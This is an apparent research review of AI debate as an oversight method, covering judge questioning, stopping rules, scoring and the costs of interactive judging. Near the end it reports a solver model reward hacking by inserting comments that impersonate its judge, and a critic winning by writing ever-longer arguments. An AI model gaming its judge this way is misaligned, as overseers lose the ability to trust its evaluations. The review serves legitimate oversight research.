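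Another explanation is that a judge who read the opening statements and asked about an obvious weakness was often asking for something the opponent was about to supply anyway. In the second round, each debater had to list the biggest flaws in the other side's argument and find quotes that disproved it. In the third, they had to respond to the criticism. This explanation fits the theoretical result that public questions don't expand what a judge can settle once there is a capable opponent.

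The judges may also have had too few chances to ask questions. With two comments, a judge can ask one question and one follow-up, but the debaters answer the follow-up in the last round, when the judge can no longer respond. The judge who caught the dishonest consultant in "Muck Man" needed three requests in a row to recover one missing passage. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds as the minimum for a reasonable exchange between the debaters, which left the judge few chances to cross-examine them.

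Both kinds of debate had the same word limits, so a debater who used 60 words to answer the judge had fewer left for rebutting the opponent. This is the right way to keep the amount of text equal, but it means that questions could improve on static debate only if they were more useful than the argument they replaced. Judges also didn't have to ask anything, and if some of them often left the comment box empty, the average difference would understate the effect of the questions they did ask.

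### When a model asks the questions

Khan and colleagues also replaced the human questioner with GPT-4-Turbo, on a separate set of 400 questions. After each round, the model reasoned privately about both sides, then wrote a question for each debater. Its prompt suggested asking about the most suspicious claims, exposing inconsistencies and pointing out unverified quotes. Several models then judged the finished transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo's questions didn't improve any judge's accuracy, and the researchers describe the overall effect as a decrease.

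A lack of room for improvement can't explain this result. In static debates, GPT-4-Turbo judged correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 92.5% when it could read the story itself. Good questions could have closed some of that gap.

The agreement between the model judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all read the same transcripts, in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions. If those questions were unhelpful, every judge would have been at a disadvantage. The other models also couldn't ask their own questions, and a weaker judge might have needed clarification that GPT-4-Turbo didn't. But accuracy didn't improve even when GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates in which it had asked the questions.

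Another test in the same study suggests why questions might do harm. GPT-4-Turbo judged much more accurately when the debaters could present only quotes than when they could also make arguments, so the arguments had helped the dishonest side. Parrish and colleagues found something similar with people, who did at least as well with quotes alone. A question prompts both debaters to explain more, which lets the dishonest one explain away awkward evidence. If the answers don't bring out new quotes, the exchange could easily leave a model judge worse off. This is a guess, since nobody has tried adding questions to debates that consist only of quotes.

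When GPT-4-Turbo ruled on the transcripts from the human experiment, its confidence matched its accuracy better in interactive debates than in static ones. Khan and colleagues think it was picking up on the human judge's comments. They had reason to suspect this, because judges in the New York University debates often wrote which side they were leaning towards. When the researchers used those transcripts to train a model judge, they removed the last comment so that the model couldn't copy the human's opinion. If a person asks the questions and a model rules, the model could copy the questioner's opinion in the same way.

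### A replication with 40 questions

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, an AI safety course project posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fleming repeated part of the experiment using the original code. GPT-4 Turbo played every role. Fleming turned off the selection of persuasive arguments, so debaters used the first argument they wrote. The run took about four hours and cost around $60.

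| Protocol | Correct verdicts out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the story or any help | 16 | 40% |
| Dishonest consultant | 13 | 32.5% |
| Honest consultant | 39 | 97.5% |
| Static debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Interactive debate | 30 | 75% |
| Judge who can read the story | 34 | 85% |

The judge got three fewer questions right in interactive debate than in static debate. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 25 percentage points in favor of static debate to about 10 in favor of interactive debate. If both protocols used the same 40 questions, the test is only slightly more sensitive. Even if the judge's results differed on only three questions, all missed in the interactive version, a gap that large would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

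In the original study, Khan and colleagues reported that human judges were equally accurate in interactive and static debate, while model judges were less accurate in interactive debate. The replication used a model judge, and its result points in the same direction. Fleming, however, describes interactive debate as having done slightly better in the original study, and suggests that questions may help only when debaters are more persuasive. That explanation isn't needed, because the two studies don't contradict each other.

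The write-up also miscalculates the average accuracy for consultancy as 57.5%. The rows for honest and dishonest consultants add up to 52 correct verdicts out of 80, or 65%. This error doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of debate. The judge with access to the story got only one more answer right than the judge in static debate, so questioning the debaters could hardly have improved accuracy here, unlike in the larger model experiment.

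### Later studies that don't test questioning

Kenton and colleagues left interactive debate out of their 2024 study, citing Khan and colleagues' finding that it brought no improvement with human or model judges. This was a missed opportunity, because the study covered nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The most useful question in a debate about a hidden story is often a request for a particular passage, whereas a judge in a debate about a proof would more likely ask a debater to justify a step or work through an example. A null result for the first kind of question is weak evidence about whether the second kind helps.

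The study contains an indirect test of whether questions help in consultancy. When Kenton and colleagues shortened consultancies from three turns to one, they found no significant change in the model judges' accuracy. With only one turn, the consultant can't answer any questions. The answers therefore can't have helped these judges much, unless the consultant's later arguments lowered their accuracy by as much as the answers raised it.

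Rahman and colleagues let human judges question both debaters in their study of contested claims about COVID-19. Judges were right in 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies, with 448 sessions of each. They could ask questions in both formats, and the study had no static debates. So, as in the New York University experiment, the gap measures the benefit of a second debater for judges who can already ask questions.

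The consultancies still show that asking questions can do little to protect judges from being misled. Judges recorded an answer before each session. In 140 consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. In 83 others, the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant was honest. Of these judges, 75% switched to the right answer.

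The judges could distinguish honest consultants from dishonest ones to some extent, and their questions may have helped. But dishonest consultants still persuaded about half of them to abandon a correct belief. Having an opposing debater seems to have protected judges better, at least those with mainstream views on COVID-19. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. Among judges with skeptical views, answer changes did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

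The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had the most human participants of the three, with 507. The participants only read debates that the researchers had generated in advance, so the results can't show what questioning the debaters would have added.

The study does provide newer evidence on how a model performs as the questioner, though only in consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct answer 84.4% of the time before questioning the consultant and 76.6% afterwards (*p* = 0.041). When it only read debates, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (*p* = 0.068). Claude Sonnet 4 already had a lot of knowledge about these topics, so an expert arguing for the wrong answer could usually only mislead it, and being able to ask questions didn't prevent this.

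In another condition, Carro and colleagues first gave the judge model a true or false general belief about the topic. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those with a false one, so overall accuracy barely changed. This is what one would expect if the consultant often persuaded the judge regardless of which answer was right.

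There don't seem to be any newer published tests of a model questioning two debaters. The simulations from September 2026 in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 involved only one expert. The evidence that a model's questions make debate worse comes from GPT-4-Turbo, in early 2024, and from Fleming's 40 questions with the same model. Models have since become far better at finding the weak point in an argument and at defending arguments, so the result may no longer hold.

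## Letting the judge decide when to stop

A judge who decides when the debate ends can stop after one round if the answer is clear and continue if it isn't, so the debate could be only as long as the question needs. This could also make debaters more honest, because lying is riskier when the opponent may get another round to expose the lie. The prospect of another round could deter lying even if judges rarely asked for one.

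### The price of a round

In the New York University experiment, a judge's score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who enters 50% and stops immediately gets −1, and one who ends with 1% on the correct answer gets −6.6 before any penalty.

Michael and colleagues included the turn penalty because judges could otherwise keep going until the debaters had quoted the whole story. Quoting an average story in full would take 56 rounds and lower the judge's score by 2.8 points, while a judge who starts at 50% can gain at most 1 point. The interface showed judges the score they would get for each possible correct answer if they stopped at that point. A leaderboard ranked judges by average score, but their hourly pay didn't depend on their scores.

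The penalty doesn't depend on the credence the judge enters, so judges maximize their expected score by reporting their final belief honestly. They do seem to have a reason to misreport their earlier credences, although Michael and colleagues say they have none. Earlier credences don't affect the score, but the debaters can see them, so a judge who believes 60% might announce 30% to make a debater look harder for evidence.

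Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, with no penalty for additional turns. With a penalty, a debater who expected to lose might have argued badly to end the debate sooner.

### When another round pays

A judge with credence *p* in one answer expects to score *p* log₂(*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) by stopping now, ignoring penalties already paid. This is the negative of the judge's uncertainty, *H*(*p*), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at complete certainty. One more round costs 0.05, so it pays if

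*H*(*p*) − E[*H*(*p′*)] > 0.05

where *p′* is the judge's credence after the round and E is the average over the outcomes the judge considers possible.

Suppose a judge is at 0.7 and expects another round to lead to 0.9 with probability 2/3 or to 0.3 with probability 1/3.

1. The judge's uncertainty now is *H*(0.7) = 0.88 bits.
2. It would be 0.47 bits at 0.9, and 0.88 bits at 0.3.
3. The expected uncertainty after the round is (2/3 × 0.47) + (1/3 × 0.88) = 0.61 bits.
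4. The expected fall is 0.27 bits, more than five times the penalty, so the judge should continue.

The two possible credences must average out to 0.7, because a judge who expected their credence to rise on average should already have raised it.

In choosing the penalty, Michael and colleagues reasoned that another round would be worthwhile for a judge at 90% confidence even if it raised that confidence by only 2 percentage points. That rise would reduce uncertainty by 0.07 bits, but the judge can't count on becoming more confident. If a rise and an equal fall are equally likely, a judge at 90% must expect a change of about 7.5 points to offset the penalty, and a judge at 50% must expect about 13. The penalty is therefore a stronger reason to stop than their example suggests. Above about 99.4%, another round can't be worthwhile, because the remaining uncertainty is less than the 0.05-bit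 penalty.

Looking only one round ahead can also make a judge stop too early, because the first questions in a cross-examination may reveal nothing by themselves. If three linked questions would together reduce uncertainty by 0.3 bits, they are worth their combined penalty of 0.15, even if the first would not be worth asking alone. Stopping at the start would have given a score of −1. The judge who caught the consultant in "Muck Man" did better than that, scoring about −0.6 despite nine turns, but the judge in "The Cool War" consultancy ended at 40% after 11 turns and scored between −1.8 and −1.9.

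### Judges who stopped too soon

Judges often ended debates too early. In 6 of the 24 wrong debate verdicts (25%), the judge stopped after a single round, and in another 2 (8%), the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. The corresponding shares in consultancy were 8% and 4%. Stopping after one round is particularly risky in debate because neither debater has yet responded to the other.

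Michael and colleagues illustrate the problem with a debate about the story "The Avenger". Robert, a superhuman created for his logic, has killed a scientist named Peter. The question is what the reader understands about this opening scene by the end of the passage. The correct answer is that Robert feels emotional about the killing despite being logical, and the wrong one is that cold logic has won him over completely.

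The honest debater quoted the narrator describing a void and a tear running down his cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic" and saying that he doesn't comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. The judge complained that the honest debater relied on early information and had a weak argument. The judge also said that they wouldn't normally decide after one round but that a follow-up was unlikely. They ended the debate with 70% on the wrong answer, up from 50% at the start.

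Another round could easily have helped. The question was about the opening scene, so the judge needed early information. By the dishonest debater's own summary, the story jumps back in time after the killing, so Robert's speech about logic happens before the tear, although it appears later in the text. The honest debater could have argued that Robert had changed.

Michael and colleagues call this verdict highly confident, but a credence of 70% is not very high and left the judge with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. A second round was worthwhile if the judge expected it to move their credence by 12 points in either direction. The comment about no follow-up suggests that the judge expected a smaller change. In that case, the judge may have followed the stopping rule correctly but badly forecast how much a second round would move their credence.

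The researchers explain early endings in general differently: judging another round takes time and effort, which they hadn't counted. A judge who finds a round tedious effectively loses more than 0.05 by continuing. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this effort in theory by the number of queries the judge has to make to the transcript. By that measure, even a long debate can take little effort to judge if the judge needs to check only a few places in it.

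Overconfidence probably contributed too. A judge who is 95% confident expects to gain at most 0.29 bits from further debate. But in human debates, judges who were at least that confident were right only 88% of the time, which corresponds to 0.53 bits of uncertainty. Such a judge could stop too early even if another round took no effort.

The proposed remedy is to require at least one extra round after the first, and after any change of sides. Michael and colleagues also suggest a larger reward for being correct. The compulsory round seems more reliable because it works even if the judge's forecast is wrong. A larger reward mainly helps a judge who knows another round would be useful but doesn't want to make the effort.

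If the extra round had corrected all eight of these verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some judges would still have been wrong, others might have abandoned a correct verdict, and a judge who wanted to stop may read the extra round carelessly. Michael and colleagues don't report how many of the 130 correct verdicts came after a single round, so it's unclear how risky stopping there was. If about a quarter of them came that early, one-round verdicts were no less accurate than the rest.

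### Scores worse than a coin flip

The table shows the judges' average scores, which beat the −1 of a coin flip only in human debate. The second column is from Michael and colleagues. The third adds back the penalty of 0.05 per round. The fourth shows what judges would have averaged before penalties if they had always given their chosen answer a credence equal to the accuracy in that condition, such as 84% in human debate.

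| Condition | Average score | Without the turn penalty | With credence equal to accuracy, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | −0.89 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4 debate | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.83 |

The turn penalty explains only about half of the gap between the actual scores and those in the last column. The rest comes from credences that didn't match the judges' accuracy. Compared with entering 50%, one wrong verdict at 99% loses almost six times as many points as one correct verdict at 99% gains.

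Judges can score below −1 and still have learned something, as even in human consultancy they were right 74% of the time. That is much better than a coin flip for someone who needs only a verdict, but someone who wants to act on the judge's stated confidence has more reason to worry. According to advice from the participants' feedback sessions, a judge who isn't getting much information from GPT-4 should consider ending with low confidence. This is sensible under the scoring rule, but it leaves the question unanswered.

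### Do extra rounds improve the verdict?

A judge can only benefit from controlling a debate's length if some debates are worth extending. The evidence for model judges is rather discouraging. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, and the model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held up as the debates got longer, but weaker judges became less accurate, with GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy falling significantly after the second round. In consultancy, by contrast, extra rounds made the judges more accurate.

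Khan and colleagues infer that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive to model judges over time. But they also had GPT-4-Turbo rate how persuasive the candidate arguments were in each round, and its ratings fell over the debate for the dishonest debater and rose for the honest one. Perhaps the weaker judges lost track of longer transcripts. Khan and colleagues also say GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't deliberate effectively as the rounds continued.

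Khan and colleagues fixed the length of debates at three rounds for human judges, partly because the New York University judges had stopped too soon. In a survey of 16 of their human judges, 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first. These judges couldn't end a debate early, so the survey doesn't show when they would have stopped if allowed to.

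Cooperative debate can also go on too long. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested one to five rounds of feedback, with no opposing sides, between Llama-3 and Gemma-2. Final accuracy was highest after one round, at 79.7%. In longer exchanges, Llama-3 sometimes got stuck in loops.

### One critique instead of a debate

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether replies add anything to the opening statements. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, then decided whether it agreed with the answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct and, unlike the judges in the story experiments, saw everything the debaters saw. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

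Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. It made no significant difference in the other two. One of the gains shrank from 14 points to 7 under a simpler prompt.

The researchers then removed the replies, leaving the judge with the proposer's answer and the opening statements. In the three pairings where debate helped, macro-F1 did not change significantly and 94–99% of the verdicts stayed the same, so essentially all of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

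One of the programming problems shows that a single message can be enough for the judge to decide. The program had to construct a tree, a network with no loops, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's code rejected totals below *n*, the number of points in the tree, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the code. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave an example that the code would get wrong. The judge worked out the minimum again, traced an impossible case with three points and a total of 3, and rejected the code. These checks settled the question, so the judge didn't need a reply.

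*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of the study, also describes a failure. The proposer's code gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection after writing a table of checks that included a special case for *n* = 0 that wasn't in the code. Further rounds might have let the critic point out the judge's mistake. But in the two pairings where debate didn't help, the full debates did no better than the openings. The critics in those pairings were no better than the judges at recognizing wrong answers, and the judges often summarized the critic's claims instead of checking them.

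These results may not carry over to stories the judge can't read. A judge can work through a failing input alone but can't look up the sentence after a misleading quote, so a reply in a story debate may contain new evidence as well as more argument. The study also compared the openings alone with the openings plus one further round, so it didn't test long debates.

The judges also didn't ask questions. In describing their consultancy condition, Elasky and colleagues say that questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B, and that they left the questions out for simplicity. They don't report the size of the effect.

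### The threat of another round

Extra rounds could be useful even if they never change a verdict. Michael and colleagues argue that when a debate can always continue, debaters are under constant pressure not to lie. They suggest this is one reason their debates helped judges while Parrish and colleagues' earlier one- and two-turn debates didn't, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

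The debaters' scoring rule shows how the threat of another round might deter lying. Suppose a debater who doesn't lie expects the judge to end with 50% credence in their answer, for a score of −1. A lie would raise that credence to 80% if nobody exposes it, for a score of −0.32, but lower it to 5% if the opponent does, for a score of −4.32. Lying then improves the debater's expected score only if the chance of exposure is below 17%. If the opponent would expose the lie 60% of the time when given a reply, a 30% chance of another round makes the chance of exposure 18%, and the debater does slightly better by not lying. In a final round announced beforehand, the opponent can't reply, so the chance of exposure is zero.

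This assumes that the chance of another round doesn't depend on the lie, which may not be true of a human judge. A convincing lie makes the judge more confident and so more likely to stop. Judges who stopped immediately after changing sides gave the opponent no chance to respond to the argument that had persuaded them. If debaters learned that judges behave this way, they would have a reason to save a persuasive lie until it could end the debate. A compulsory round after a change of sides would therefore help maintain the threat of a reply, as well as correct some wrong verdicts.

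Software could also provide this deterrent by ending each debate at a random point, because the debaters still wouldn't know which turn would be the last. This would avoid the problem of judges stopping as soon as a lie succeeds, but it would waste rounds on easy questions and cut short some debates on difficult ones.

Experiments differ in what they tell debaters about when the debate will end. Carro and colleagues told their debater models that the debate would last three rounds, so a debater could work out which argument was its last. Michael and colleagues told GPT-4 only that the judge would eventually end the debate. Neither group trained the models on debate outcomes. Such models might still take the risk of exposure into account, but they haven't been trained with a penalty for lying in debates.

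The May 2026 study has the same limitation. It found that replies hardly changed the verdicts, but it tested finished models, and Elasky and colleagues explicitly leave open whether replies are useful in training. A perfect deterrent to lying would leave few lies for replies to expose, so replies would rarely change verdicts. Finding little effect on verdicts therefore doesn't rule out deterrence. A direct test would train one group of debaters on debates with a known last round and another on debates that might always continue, then compare how often their opening statements contain false claims.

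### Automatic stopping rules

When a model is the judge, software can decide when to stop. Most published stopping rules are for cooperative multi-agent debate, so they usually end the debate once further discussion seems unlikely to change the answer.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024) is closer to debate with opposing sides. Two advocates argue before a judge model, which scores both after each round and writes feedback they can use in their next arguments. The debate ends when the scores stop changing much or the exchange exceeds its token budget. A jury of models then votes on the winner.

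*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has several model judges debate a verdict. After each round, a statistical model estimates the distribution of the judges' collective rate of correct answers. The debate stops once a test finds that this distribution is similar enough from one round to the next. But a stable group can still be wrong, for example if all the judges share a misconception.

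In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) adapted a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting data. Three models discuss a question, and after each round a judge model scores how closely they agree, from 0 to 1. Morandi first used 40 practice questions per subject to estimate how likely each score is when the group ends up right and when it ends up wrong. Each new score adds the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods to a running total. The discussion stops when the total goes above 2.94 or below −2.94, which corresponds to a target error rate of 5% in each direction. If neither happens, it stops after eight rounds.

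Morandi compared this rule with a fixed five rounds and with a majority vote without discussion, on 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU).

| Questions | Method | Average rounds | Model calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Vote without discussion | 1 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Mathematics | Five fixed rounds | 5 | 15 | 99.0% |
| Mathematics | Wald's test | 1.01 | 4.06 | 97.0% |
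| Exam questions | Vote without discussion | 1 | 3 | 94.4% |
| Exam questions | Five fixed rounds | 5 | 15 | 93.8% |
| Exam questions | Wald's test | 7.99 | 31.96 | 94.2% |

On the mathematics problems, the rule used 3.7 times fewer model calls than five fixed rounds. On the exam questions, it ran to the eight-round limit 99.5% of the time and used 2.1 times as many calls as the fixed rounds. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, and the vote without discussion did as well as any other method with the fewest model calls.

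The rule failed to save calls on the exam questions because the models agreed whether or not they were right. In the practice data, the average agreement score was 0.93 when the group's answer was correct and 0.95 when it was wrong, so a high score gave no reason to stop. For mathematics, the average was 0.85 for correct answers and 0.38 for wrong ones. Morandi argues that the practice questions are therefore useful as a warning, since they show before the full run that the judge's scores are uninformative.

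*Meta-Moderator*, from August 2026, has better evidence that choosing when to stop can improve accuracy. Accuracy was lower on all five test sets when its trained moderator only picked the answer after three fixed rounds than when it also decided when to stop. The drop ranged from 2 points on school mathematics to 10 points on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. The debaters were copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got many more questions wrong than Morandi's models and so had more room to improve. The moderator had also been trained to do both jobs together, so fixing the number of rounds may have put it at a disadvantage.

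Applying these rules to oversight would be difficult. Morandi's version needs practice questions with known answers from the same subject, and overseers may not have any for the questions they most need help with. Agreement also can't be used to decide when to stop if the debaters have to defend opposing answers until the end. A rule could instead stop the debate when the judge's credence reaches a threshold, but a dishonest debater who knew the threshold could try to reach it with a single persuasive lie. Morandi raises a similar concern about agents that agree convincingly on a wrong answer, and hasn't tested the rule against them.

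## What interaction costs

Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were equally accurate in static and interactive debate, so any extra effort that interaction required did not measurably improve their accuracy. Most of the drawbacks of interaction have not been measured. Published wages and waiting times allow a rough estimate of what the judge's time costs, but there are no such figures for the harm a judge does by revealing an opinion to the debaters, or for the effect of making a model's questions part of training.

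### Waiting for the debaters

In the static protocols of Khan and colleagues, the software generated the whole transcript before the judge opened it. In the interactive ones, it could prepare only the first round, because the later rounds depended on the judge's comments. Each new round typically took 30 to 60 seconds to generate, and a three-round debate has two of these waits. At $35 an hour, they cost

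2 × 30 seconds × $35 / 3,600 ≈ $0.58

2 × 60 seconds × $35 / 3,600 ≈ $1.17

per judgment. Khan and colleagues published the wage and the waiting times but not this cost. It also leaves out the time a judge spends thinking of questions and writing them, which nobody seems to have measured.

Across the project, judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes, or about $5.40, each. Waiting therefore adds roughly 10–20%. The comparison is rough because the average already includes the waits in the interactive sessions.

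Part of the delay probably came from selecting persuasive arguments. The software requested 48 drafts per debater in each round to get 16 candidates of an acceptable length. A debater that writes a single argument might reply much faster, though one that reasons at length first could be slower.

With human debaters, the problem is scheduling. Participants in the New York University experiment could log in and take a turn whenever they liked, but Michael and colleagues also set weekly working times so that debates could run almost live. Two human debaters have to wait for each other even when the judge says nothing, so the judge's turn accounts for only part of the delay. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of the design, engineering and logistics. They don't estimate how much time the judge's participation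 added.

### Reusing a transcript

Researchers can show a static transcript to as many judges as they like. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements and produced 200 debate transcripts, one for each pair in each order. They collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models across the debates and consultancies. An interactive debate follows one judge's questions. Other people can read it afterwards, but only as static judges of a conversation that someone else directed.

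Interaction also makes it harder to reverse the order of the answers. Model judges often favor an answer because of its position, so Khan and colleagues had them judge each debate twice, with the answers and arguments swapped the second time. In static debates this takes no new writing, because the debaters' prompts never mention the letters A and B or the opponent's name. Human judges use names and letters in their comments, so the interactive prompts have to include them, and after a swap the comments would refer to the wrong debater. The researchers therefore had to run a separate interactive debate for each order.

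Interactive judging can require many more debates than static judging. If four model judges each rule on 400 questions in both orders, static judging needs 400 debates, but letting every judge ask its own questions raises the number to 3,200. Khan and colleagues avoided this by giving all the model judges the same transcripts, which included GPT-4-Turbo's questions.

### Paying for more verdicts instead

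The same money could pay for a second judge's verdict. Several judges had ruled on each question under each protocol, so Khan and colleagues could test combining their verdicts. The most successful methods weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence. Suppose one judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being right, and two others give it 40% and 45%. A majority vote picks B by two to one, but adding up the percentages gives A 180 and B 120, so A wins.

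Weighting by confidence raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The table compares this with interaction, using an average of about $5.40 per verdict and excluding the cost of running the models.

| Option | Approximate cost of judges per question | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| One static verdict | $5.40 | 88% |
| One interactive verdict | $6 to $6.60, plus time to write questions | 88% |
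| Six pooled verdicts | $32 | Up to 98% |

An extra verdict costs roughly five to nine times as much as the two waits, so pooling verdicts is expensive. But pooling improved accuracy, unlike interaction. It helped under every protocol, so it can also be combined with interaction.

The pooled verdicts came from separately generated transcripts, so an honest debater that overlooked the decisive quote in one debate might have found it in another. Pooling could therefore correct the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges', and Khan and colleagues leave open which mattered more. Six judges reading a single transcript might gain much less, because they would all miss a quote that isn't in it. Reaching 98% may require generating six debates per question as well as hiring six judges, although the debates can be prepared in advance.

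Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times, apparently from the same transcript, and took the majority vote. Three votes cut its errors by 19%, or about 4 percentage points, and further votes added nothing. So some of the benefit probably remains without new debates. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards (*p* = 0.028). For panels of model judges, however, neither voting nor discussion significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges.

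### What the judge gives away

When a judge reveals a doubt, an honest debater can explain things better, but a dishonest one can tailor its next argument to the judge. No experiment seems to have measured whether such tailoring makes judges less accurate. Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, but this doesn't rule out harm from tailoring, because useful questions could have offset it.

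The closest evidence comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, who found that models tended to defend the side that suited the judge rather than the side that matched their own answers. They started with 300 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which four models gave consistent answers when the wording changed. Before a debate or consultancy, a model read a description of a judge whose outlook clashed with its own answer, and then picked a side. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

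This experiment couldn't show any harm to accuracy, because the questions had no correct answers. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also had instructions to be objective and not to play the person described. In most debate experiments the debaters can't change sides, so they could tailor their arguments to the judge but not their answer. In this experiment, the debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they had originally believed, so choosing a side to please the judge may have been a poor strategy.

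A fairly simple direct test would be to run interactive debates, show the debaters the judge's credence in half of them, and compare the judges' accuracy between the two halves. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' beliefs but never showed them to the debaters.

The judge's comments also reveal the judge's opinion to anyone who reads the transcript later. Khan and colleagues therefore deleted the judge's last comment from each of the New York University debates they used to train a model judge, and deleted all the judge's comments from the example debates they put in a model judge's prompt.

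The debaters' replies presumably stayed in, so the model would have seen answers to questions that had been removed. A few of these examples still raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Khan and colleagues don't report how much worse the models would have done with the comments left in.

### Questions inside the training loop

Debate is ultimately meant to train models. A model would argue in many practice debates and receive a reward whenever it persuades the judge. If the judge is interactive, something has to respond to the debaters in every debate.

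People can't judge debates interactively at scale. At nine minutes each, a hypothetical 100,000 practice debates would take 15,000 hours and cost more than $500,000 at the wage Khan and colleagues paid. Training would also have to pause whenever a judge was thinking. A static human judge would be expensive too, but people can rule on a sample of finished debates, and a model can learn to predict their rulings. Michael and colleagues propose a similar approach for interactive debate, in which a judge model learns from human judgments and gets further human supervision as the debaters improve.

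Training a judge to ask good questions is harder than training it to rule, because for questions there is no set of correct answers to train on. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described training a judge to rule by showing it the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. For a judge that takes part in the debate, Anthropic suggested reinforcement learning, in which the judge would have to learn by trial and error which questions lead to better rulings.

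Anthropic left interaction for later work. In its experiments, each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing the other's, and the judge read both. The debaters' rewards depended on how strongly the judge favored one answer over the other. Earlier models had struggled to stay coherent and respond to each other over several rounds.

More recent training still uses judges that only read. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to write solutions to mathematics problems and then criticize them. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. It read each finished exchange without asking questions and voted eight times on whether the solution's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in the solution's favor, and the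 critic's reward was the share against it.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). Its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer.

But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms got longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless something restricts the players. They capped criticisms at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run.

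A judge that asks questions would give the debaters something else to exploit. A model in training could learn to write arguments that attract easy questions, or to bury a weak step where the judge is unlikely to ask about it. No published training run seems to have tested this. Questions could also help when the word limit stops a critic from explaining a subtle error. The judge could ask for more detail only where needed, which might be safer than allowing long criticisms everywhere.

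Interaction would also make training slower. Eight votes on one exchange take fairly little compute because they share a transcript. If each of the eight judges asked its own question, the debate would split into eight. The training method already generates several alternative responses at a randomly chosen turn and plays each one out to the end, and every one of these branches would need new questions and answers. Even without questions, debate took more training steps to reach its peak than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

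### When the cost is likely to be repaid

For a human judge, interaction is worthwhile if it adds less cost than the gain in accuracy multiplied by the cost of a wrong verdict. Suppose waiting and writing questions add $2 to each judgment, and the questions raise accuracy by 4 percentage points. Interaction is then worthwhile whenever a mistake costs more than $2 / 0.04 = $50. Many decisions that need an expert's help easily pass that threshold, so cost is hardly an obstacle for a small number of important questions. It is less certain that accuracy would rise at all. A rise is most likely when the judge needs a specific fact that a debater can look up and that no opponent is about to supply.

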